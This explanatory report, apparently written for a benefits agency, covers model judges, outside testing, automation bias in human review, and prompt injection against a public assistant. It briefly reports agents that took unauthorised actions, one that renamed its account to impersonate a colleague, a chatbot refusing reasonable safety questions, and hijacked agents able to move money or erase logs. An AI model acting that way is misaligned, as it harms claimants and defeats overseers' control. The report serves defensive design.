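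Judges do particularly well when they have a known answer to compare with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge with evidence of the real flaw agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded legal answers against official ones, wrongly accepting 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejecting 10.8%. It therefore caught about 97% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, which is a good record for a screening tool.

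The reply is less convincing for a new benefit claim, which has no official answer yet. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal exercises, found that one judge was good enough to replace a human grader on answers written by people, but not on answers written by models, which the agency would need it to check. Better models would not remove the problem of shared errors either, because Kim and colleagues found that the errors of accurate models overlap more. A better judge will probably leave fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for another model to find.

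The agency could let the judge send any case to a caseworker but never let it release a refusal or a reduced payment on its own. Caseworkers should also read a random sample of the cases the judge passes, because the flagged cases don't show how many errors it misses.

### Independent experts and outside testers

Some questions have no formula, such as whether a tenant's disability makes it unreasonable to expect her to move somewhere cheaper. An expert can decide them, but cannot read 10,000 files, and two experts may disagree. The agency will get more from a benefits lawyer's time by asking her to check that the encoded rules match the law, because a mistake in the rules would affect every case. Similarly, the peer review that Canada requires for some government systems has experts assess the system rather than individual decisions. An expert whose fee depends on whether the system launches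 is not independent.

Outside testing firms examine the whole application. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired such firms with organisations using AI. The foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a test of an insurer's chatbot, which was open to anyone without a login and drew its answers from a document of about 200 pages. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. It tested the chatbot with about 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 hostile ones.

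Verify AI found that false statements were frequent, but it could not easily tell why without seeing which passages the chatbot had retrieved. Many of the answers counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable safety questions. The firm used a model to judge nearly all the answers and concluded that such judges were "unreliable without additional safeguards", so it compared the model's judgments with those of human graders and used statistical methods to test its results. The work took about 38 hours of the testers' time and eight of the insurer's, plus less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models. Even a small agency could afford that, although these figures exclude the testing tools the firm already had.

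The second case, AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights for Relationship Managers*, concerns an assistant that finds and summarises a wealth manager's internal documents for staff, who check the results. The testing firm, LatticeFlow AI, examined accuracy, bias, resistance to manipulation and the effect of small changes such as typing errors. It had to fix serious flaws in public benchmarks before using them. For privacy reasons, the tests excluded the company's own prompts and documents and focused on the underlying model. Such a test can expose a weak model, but it gives little evidence of whether an employee asking about a particular fund will get the right figure. A benefits agency should let its testers use realistic case files with the personal details changed, or its tests will have much the same limitation.

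### Checking every output and auditing the system once

An audit estimates how often a system fails, while a check on each output can stop a particular failure. If an audit finds errors in 4% of test cases, an agency can expect about 400 errors in its next 10,000 applications, but it will not know which applicants they affect. Checking every case can find some of those applicants but may miss a pattern that an audit would reveal, such as a higher error rate for self-employed applicants.

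Audits also go out of date quickly. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents. The number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. The test was small and a stronger model might have done better, but the person who added those rules would have expected an improvement. Suppliers can also change a model without notice, as Simpson and colleagues saw when a model's errors disappeared between March and April. New errors could as easily have appeared. The agency should repeat its audit whenever it changes the prompt, the documents or the model, and at regular intervals in case the supplier has changed something.

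### When does a use need an arbiter?

The case for an external arbiter is strongest when three conditions hold:

- an error would be costly or hard to undo;
- the person relying on the output could not see the error;
- a fact or rule exists against which something outside the model can check the output.

Use (a), internal notes that their author will reread, does not meet the first two conditions. An answer about an appeal deadline in use (b), an income calculation in use (c) and a change of bank account in use (d) each meet all three.

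The same eligibility decision may also depend on whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. No table or formula can settle that question, yet an error could make one of them lose her home, and she may never see the reasoning behind the decision. A model judge can identify evidence that the first model did not use, but a qualified person still has to make the decision, even when several models agree.

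## Does human review catch a model's mistakes?

Human review catches some of a model's mistakes, but reviewers also accept errors from a model that they would not have made alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65% of the time. A benefits agency that has caseworkers review a model's output should expect both effects, and how it organises the review affects which is larger.

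### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and may specify some measures for the deployer to carry out. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

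- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

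Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, when one's own judgement would have been better. Liu and Gao explain that it produces two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong refusal because the model recommended it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a missing payslip because the model did not flag it.

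Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of a model's errors that human reviewers must catch. A caseworker could know the term "automation bias", have a working stop button and still miss half of the errors.

### Before, during or after the model acts

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action ("human in the loop") | Approves or changes each output before it takes effect | High-risk uses, such as (c), recommending who is eligible | Slow, and approval can become a habit |
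| Monitoring during action ("human on the loop") | Watches a system that acts by itself, and intervenes or stops it | Uses whose errors are visible and reversible; machinery that also has independent safety limits | The person must notice in time |
| Review afterwards | Reads a sample of outputs, or investigates complaints | Limited-risk uses, such as (b), answering questions about the rules; an addition elsewhere | The harm has already happened |

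Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, similarly propose a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. They add a "human in command", who keeps final authority over the system's purpose.

Minimal-risk uses need no oversight beyond the author's own rereading. No single form of oversight suits the adversarial public class, because the right one depends on what an attacker could reach. Someone monitoring use (d), the open assistant that can change account details, might notice a thief only after the money was gone. The agency would need to require approval, or at least a waiting period, before a new bank account took effect.

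A reviewer who sees only an agent's finished work won't see an early mistake until the run is over. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The median first fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked the log after the first few steps could have stopped it.

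Many organisations already supervise their agents closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. It reports that 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. People from the researchers' own networks were probably overrepresented, and every question was optional. The survey is good evidence that human oversight is common, but it did not measure how many mistakes people find.

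### What happens when the advice is wrong?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 that tested whether physicians catch a model's mistakes. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

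The first group averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the second group's average includes three cases with good advice, the loss on the flawed cases may have been about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects. Even so, the trial suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. These physicians had more training than most caseworkers will get, and they could choose whether to use the model.

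Experience helps reviewers catch a model's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, who believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

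| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how much a trusted suggestion can influence a specialist who has the image in front of her. They are not estimates of what happens in a clinic, because the suggestions did not come from a real product and an error rate of 30% is high.

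Supporting citations can make reviewers more likely to accept a model's mistakes. In the study of 46 physicians, those who had the wrong answer switched to the model's correct one 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But when the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 35% of the time if the model's advice had a citation, compared with 92% if it did not. The cited and uncited answers may also have differed in other ways. Still, an agency that prints a regulation number beside each recommendation should expect caseworkers to trust both correct and incorrect recommendations more.

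*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a randomised trial in which pathologists used an image model to examine lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its error made the pathologist's answer worse in only 12, which is 10% of the model's errors and 0.2% of all observations. The other 108 errors include some observations that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so pathologists probably caught fewer than 90% of the errors. Patients benefited mainly because the model made few mistakes, so a supplier who quotes only the 0.2% is largely describing the model's accuracy rather than the pathologists' review. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that high accuracy also has a drawback, because people who rarely see an error are more likely to let one through.

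### Do people and models do better together?

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

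Later trials with physicians fit the pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but physicians working with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

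Recchia and colleagues asked whether people can judge answers outside their knowledge. They gave 192 participants difficult questions on which an early version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

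The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had more encouraging results. They concluded that its participants had probably succeeded because they had information the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A caseworker still has some information of this kind. She may have spoken to the applicant, or know that a local employer issues confusing payslips. Her review is most likely to improve accuracy when the agency gives her time to use that information, and least likely to when she sees only the file the model has already processed.

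### When the model checks the clinician

A person can also make the decisions while the model checks them for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult in 15 clinics in Nairobi. It ran in the background while clinicians typed their notes, diagnoses and prescriptions. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow one offered optional advice. A red alert stayed on screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

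Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians who read the records. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. The researchers found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt no better. The tool's design affected whether clinicians used it. They had to open an earlier version themselves, and did so in only about 60% of visits. In testing, too many alerts led them to start ignoring the tool. The researchers worked for the clinic company and for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

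In a larger test of outcomes in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, and the researchers found no sign that the tool harmed anyone.

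An expert panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged about 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the clinicians probably ignored too much of it. The only warning in Article 14 is about trusting a system too much, but a caseworker who dismisses a correct warning can do just as much harm.

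### Can overseers stop a discriminatory system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well in a real task.

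About a third of the participants decided without a model. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove bias about nationality. Yet the professionals often did not follow the models. Even when the gap in grades was wide, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either model.

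In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. They oversaw statistical models rather than language models, but their task was much like a caseworker's. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which people choosing candidates to interview followed the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

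Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness where a higher score is fairer, an AI system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters selected from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those selected by recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest selections came from recruiters who read the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Recruiters may have done better than the professionals in the European experiment because they could look beyond the AI's list, whereas those professionals had to choose one of two people.

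### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. If they can't, the rule fails, and it also lets a government adopt a faulty algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite other researchers who call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

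Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Canada's requirement to publish an impact assessment and a peer review meets part of this proposal, but it does not give the public a veto.

The main reply to doubts about human oversight is that it fails when organisations design it badly. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite British child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and human operators who intervened when an autonomous car was in danger. In their own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. They concluded that the AI Act should require tests of oversight.

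The rate at which reviewers catch errors varies too much between experiments to conclude that people cannot oversee a model. But Green is right that the agency should have to show that its caseworkers catch errors before it counts their approval as a safeguard, because the agency chooses the caseload, the screen and the training.

### Which remedies improve review?

Liu and Gao cite research in which deciding before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. The first of the two Kenyan studies also supports this practice, since the clinician there writes something before the model responds. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, however. The 46 physicians had their own answers to compare with the model's, and still gave up a correct one about a third of the time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first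 opinion or the second.

But a caseworker who decides every case from scratch saves no time. The agency could instead hide the model's recommendation in a random tenth of cases. Comparing those decisions with the rest would also show how much the recommendations influence caseworkers.

General warnings do little, but a more specific one did better in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers calculated from the scores of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

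It is unclear from the trial which of the two parts helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models often make the same mistakes. If they miss a natural error, a green light could wrongly reassure the caseworker.

**Making the output easy to check.** According to research summarised by Liu and Gao, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output takes much less effort than doing the task. For example, a paragraph on why an applicant seems ineligible is hard to check, but a reviewer can check an income figure in a few seconds if the payslip the model took it from is shown beside it.

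An agency could slip invented cases with known mistakes into caseworkers' queues, as airport security does with its screeners. The results would give the agency a catch rate and show caseworkers which errors they miss, feedback that the European professionals said they lacked. The agency would need to plant enough errors to get a useful estimate. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. The two physician trials planted errors to measure reliance, and did not test whether regular planting makes reviewers more alert. The agency must also make sure that no invented decision reaches a real applicant.

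A caseworker who handles 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with a "tight schedule" and many cases to review. A systematic review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that mental workload makes automation bias worse. None of these experiments establishes a safe number of cases per day. An agency could measure the share of the model's mistakes that reviewers catch at several caseloads, then set its limit below the point where that share starts to fall.

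Reviewers need real authority to overrule the model, or review is a formality. A caseworker who must write a page of reasons to disagree, but can agree with one click, will agree too often. Authority alone is not enough. The professionals in the European experiment were free to overrule the fair model, and partly used that freedom to favour the kind of applicants they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend giving clear guidance on when to override and regularly monitoring the results for bias. The agency could require a short reason for both agreeing and disagreeing in a sample of cases, so that neither is the easier choice.

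### What review costs

If a proper check takes ten minutes, reviewing 10,000 applications takes 1,667 hours, or about 222 working days. Running the model costs little by comparison. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the experts it assists.

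The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also reports its confidence, and an oversight policy determines which answers go to a clinician. The researchers searched for the cheapest policy that would reach a chosen reliability, then tested it on cases not used in the search.

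| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases needing review to reach 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

Over 10,000 cases, the slightly more accurate system would need 960 more reviews, or 160 hours at ten minutes each. The ability to single out wrong answers for review is what matters. These percentages apply to one kind of audit, one family of policies and an assumed model of the reviewer. For a policy that either accepts an answer or sends it to a clinician, researchers can replay saved results without observing clinicians at work, so the actual harm could be greater than estimated if tired clinicians approve errors. A system that is right 76% of the time would also be far too unreliable for deciding benefits.

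*Knowing What You Know* (2026) tests a separate program for choosing which cases people review. The program was trained on past records to predict whether a reviewer would confirm the model's answer. When reviewers could check only 20% of cases, sending them the cases where the model was least confident left 36.3% of the answers that needed correcting unreviewed. Using the program's predictions instead left 29.1% unreviewed.

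The following results assume the agency's earlier figures of 400 errors in 10,000 cases and a caseworker who catches 60% of the errors she sees.

| Who reviews what | Hours at ten minutes each | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,667 | 160 |
| 20%, chosen by the program | 333 | About 230 |
| 20%, chosen by the model's confidence | 333 | About 247 |

Doing a fifth of the review work would leave less than 50% more errors. But the program learns from what reviewers confirmed. If they regularly approved a certain kind of wrong refusal, it would classify such refusals as safe to skip. The agency would need to check a random sample of the skipped cases to find out whether this was happening.

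The agency also cannot skip reviews where the supplier's terms or the law require a person to review every refusal. It could then use the predictions to divide its caseworkers' time, with a few minutes for each routine case and half an hour for each doubtful one.

### How to test the overseers

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. In one, an auditor would use a checklist to ask whether the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and identifies organisations that have done nothing, but the 44 physicians in Pakistan would have passed most of it.

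The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system while researchers count the errors they detect and correct. This directly measures how well the oversight works, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another office or a later version of the model. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. For a high-risk use, that would rely too much on the checklist, which can give a clear answer even when the overseers miss most errors.

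In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and found that most concern processes and documents, while only a minority directly address a risk specific to AI.

Automation bias can be hard to test for. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that proving it requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided. A miscalculated income has a right answer to compare against, but a question of fair hiring may not, because EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and a provider's statistical measure of fairness does not settle whether a decision was fair.

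The benefits agency could test whether its caseworkers catch the model's mistakes on a modest budget. It would take 200 closed cases whose correct outcome it knows and plant errors in the model's recommendations for 50 of them. Half of its caseworkers would see the recommendations and half would decide without them, all at their normal caseload. The agency would then count the planted errors the first group approved and the correct recommendations it overruled, and check whether that group made fewer mistakes than both the second group and the model alone.

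To test for discrimination, the agency could add pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, and check whether the caseworkers treat them alike. People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the agency should mix the test files into ordinary work where it can do so safely. It should also repeat the experiment when the model, the screen or the caseload changes.

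## What changes when the system is open to a hostile public?

When anyone can use a system, its average error rate is no longer a good measure of its risk, because attackers search for errors they can benefit from, repeat them and tell other people. The deployer has to plan for the worst thing the system can do, with safeguards that still work after an attack on the model succeeds.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

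Suppose that one in every 1,000 attempts to trick the benefits agency's open assistant, use (d), gets it to change somebody else's bank account. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a single attempt works and n is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
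| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Among a thousand honest customers, a one-in-1,000 error would probably affect one, who might complain. An attacker making a thousand attempts would meet the error just as often, but could then use the successful input on other people's accounts the same afternoon. The thieves who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant probably didn't each have to discover the weakness. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for attacking AI agents. Ready-made tools spare their users much of the search for weaknesses.

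Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which pushes the chance of at least one success above 63%. Sending the same text 1,000 times to a model that always rejects it would lower that chance, but few attackers would do this.

If the model becomes ten times harder to trick, an attacker just needs ten times as many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a script that tries every five seconds has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within about 14 hours. By contrast, a rule in ordinary code that blocks payments to a new bank account for seven days works as well on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first.

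### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model follows an outsider's text as if the system's operator had written it. The outsider may be the person typing in the chat window or someone who wrote a document that the model reads later.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the website's database. Developers can prevent it by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and any attached letter as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder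 by training the model to give priority to the operator's instructions or by marking the rest of the text as data, but neither method reliably separates instructions from data.

How much harm an injection does depends on what the model is connected to. If a chatbot reads only the visitor's question and the agency's published rules, someone who hijacks it gets a strange answer on her own screen, and perhaps a screenshot that embarrasses the agency. If the chatbot can also look up case files, the answer might contain another family's income. If it can also send emails or change records, the hijacker can move money, and the family that loses it isn't part of the conversation and so can't notice it happening.

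The danger grows when one system combines outside text, private data and the ability to act. Separate teams may add these months apart, and each addition can look harmless to the team making it. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

### What cybersecurity agencies advise

David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to fully prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection. They can make attacks less likely and less damaging, but should be wary of any product that claims to stop them. David C concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use ...".

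Before choosing a use, a deployer should therefore ask what would happen if a prompt injection succeeded. The agency could accept the result for a chatbot that explains published rules, but not for an assistant that can redirect a month's rent with no other check.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, applies similar reasoning to agents. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps that limit.

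The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the advice warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends blocking network connections by default where possible, and being able to halt an agent immediately. *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* (Greenberg) quotes the NCSC as saying that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance.

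In October, three US agencies added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

A reasonable reading of the joint guidance is that the assistant in use (d) may prepare a change to a claimant's bank account, but a person or a separate program must decide whether it goes through. Read literally, the guidance rules out use (d), because such a change is sensitive and not low-risk. But it also recommends human approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action, which would be pointless if agents were never involved in such actions.

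The joint guidance lists dozens of practices without estimating how much each one reduces the risk. A small agency will have to set its own priorities, and limits on what the assistant can do should come first.

### How well do current models resist?

The agency Digital Applied (2026) summarised the system card (the developer's safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding tasks, where the attacks adapted to the model's responses and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. The rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 2.09%.

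That is a fivefold improvement, but what it means in practice depends on whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If at least one of the 200 attempts worked in only 0.41% of scenarios, persistent attackers nearly always failed. If 0.41% of single attempts worked, and every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. That probability would be lower if the successes came from a few weak scenarios. A deployer comparing suppliers should ask how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a stated number of attempts.

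A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best score yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, but says the model is about as vulnerable overall to attacks on agents as two earlier models. These results date from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released two updates. Results from coding tasks also may not carry over to a benefits assistant.

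Older results show how much resistance can vary by subject. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models 250 prompts designed to make them break safety rules. The average share of safe answers ranged from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best. By subject, it ranged from 24.3% on privacy and impersonation to 95.7% on misinformation. The test had only 25 prompts per subject, and Contreras works for the company whose testing product the paper demonstrates. Even so, with a gap that wide, a deployer who looks only at a model's overall score could miss a serious weakness in the one area its system depends on.

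The joint guidance goes further, warning that gaps in current evaluations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Better resistance is still worthwhile, because an attack that needs 10,000 attempts is slower, more expensive and easier to spot than one that needs 50. But the payments also need other safeguards against theft.

### What each safeguard limits

| Safeguard | What it limits | How it can fall short |
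|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | What a hijacked model can reach | Access grows as teams add features |
| Input filters | How many hostile messages reach the model | Attackers reword their messages, and honest ones get blocked |
| Output filters | What the model can reveal | They can't undo an action |
| Action limits outside the model | What an action can do, whatever the model requests | They cover only the actions somebody thought of |
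| Confirmation of irreversible steps | Harm that nobody could repair | The request may go to the attacker |
| Rate limits | The number of attempts and of victims | Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts |
| Logging | How long an attack goes unnoticed | Somebody has to act on the alerts |
| Shutdown | The damage after somebody notices | Honest customers lose the service |

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the agency's assistant is talking to an anonymous visitor, it could read only what any visitor can read. After a customer logs in, it could open only her record. If it then reads a letter from her landlord, it would lose the ability to change her bank details, because the landlord can't change them. The rule makes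 the assistant less convenient, because it can no longer read a letter and act on it in one step.

Like the care-home robot's force limit, the rule "never change an account without proof of identity" needs to be enforced outside the model, not just written into its instructions. Instructions do have some effect. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's chat application than without them. But *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, regard such instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, under which the surrounding software blocks everything that nobody has expressly allowed. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells cloud services, but the NCSC gives much the same advice.

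Filters that search for known hostile phrases have a similar weakness, because attackers can reword a message in endless ways. The joint guidance also suggests having a second agent check each new task against policy. That may catch some attacks, but models often share errors, so the agency should add such a check but keep its fixed limits.

Confirmation works only if the request reaches the right person. If a thief is using the chat, asking "Are you sure you want to change this account?" does not protect the account holder. The agency should send the request to the phone number or address it already holds, and treat a recent change to that number as a reason to involve staff. The joint guidance adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

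Rate limits and a shutdown switch work best together. Suppose a thief finds a weakness at 2 a.m. and staff notice at 8 a.m. At one account change a minute, 360 households could lose their next payment. A cap of ten changes an hour reduces that to 60, and ordinary code that suspends the function after the fifth change in a night reduces it to five. An attacker could trigger the suspension on purpose, but the agency can more easily handle customers waiting until morning than replace 360 stolen payments.

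Logs can also reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually have to refine their approach, so David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use a tool. For example, twenty refused account changes from one visitor are a warning. The joint guidance recommends that agents be unable to edit the logs, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

### An assistant that answers and an assistant that acts

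| Safeguard | Public assistant that only answers | Public assistant that can change accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Published rules only, with no case files | The logged-in customer's own record |
| Identity check | None | A separate program, before every change |
| Filters | Abusive or off-topic content | The same, plus other people's data in replies |
| Action limits | None, because it can't act | No payment to a new bank account for seven days |
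| Confirmation | None | The account holder, through contact details already on file |
| Rate limits | Enough to control costs and slow down mass attempts | Per customer, and for the service as a whole |
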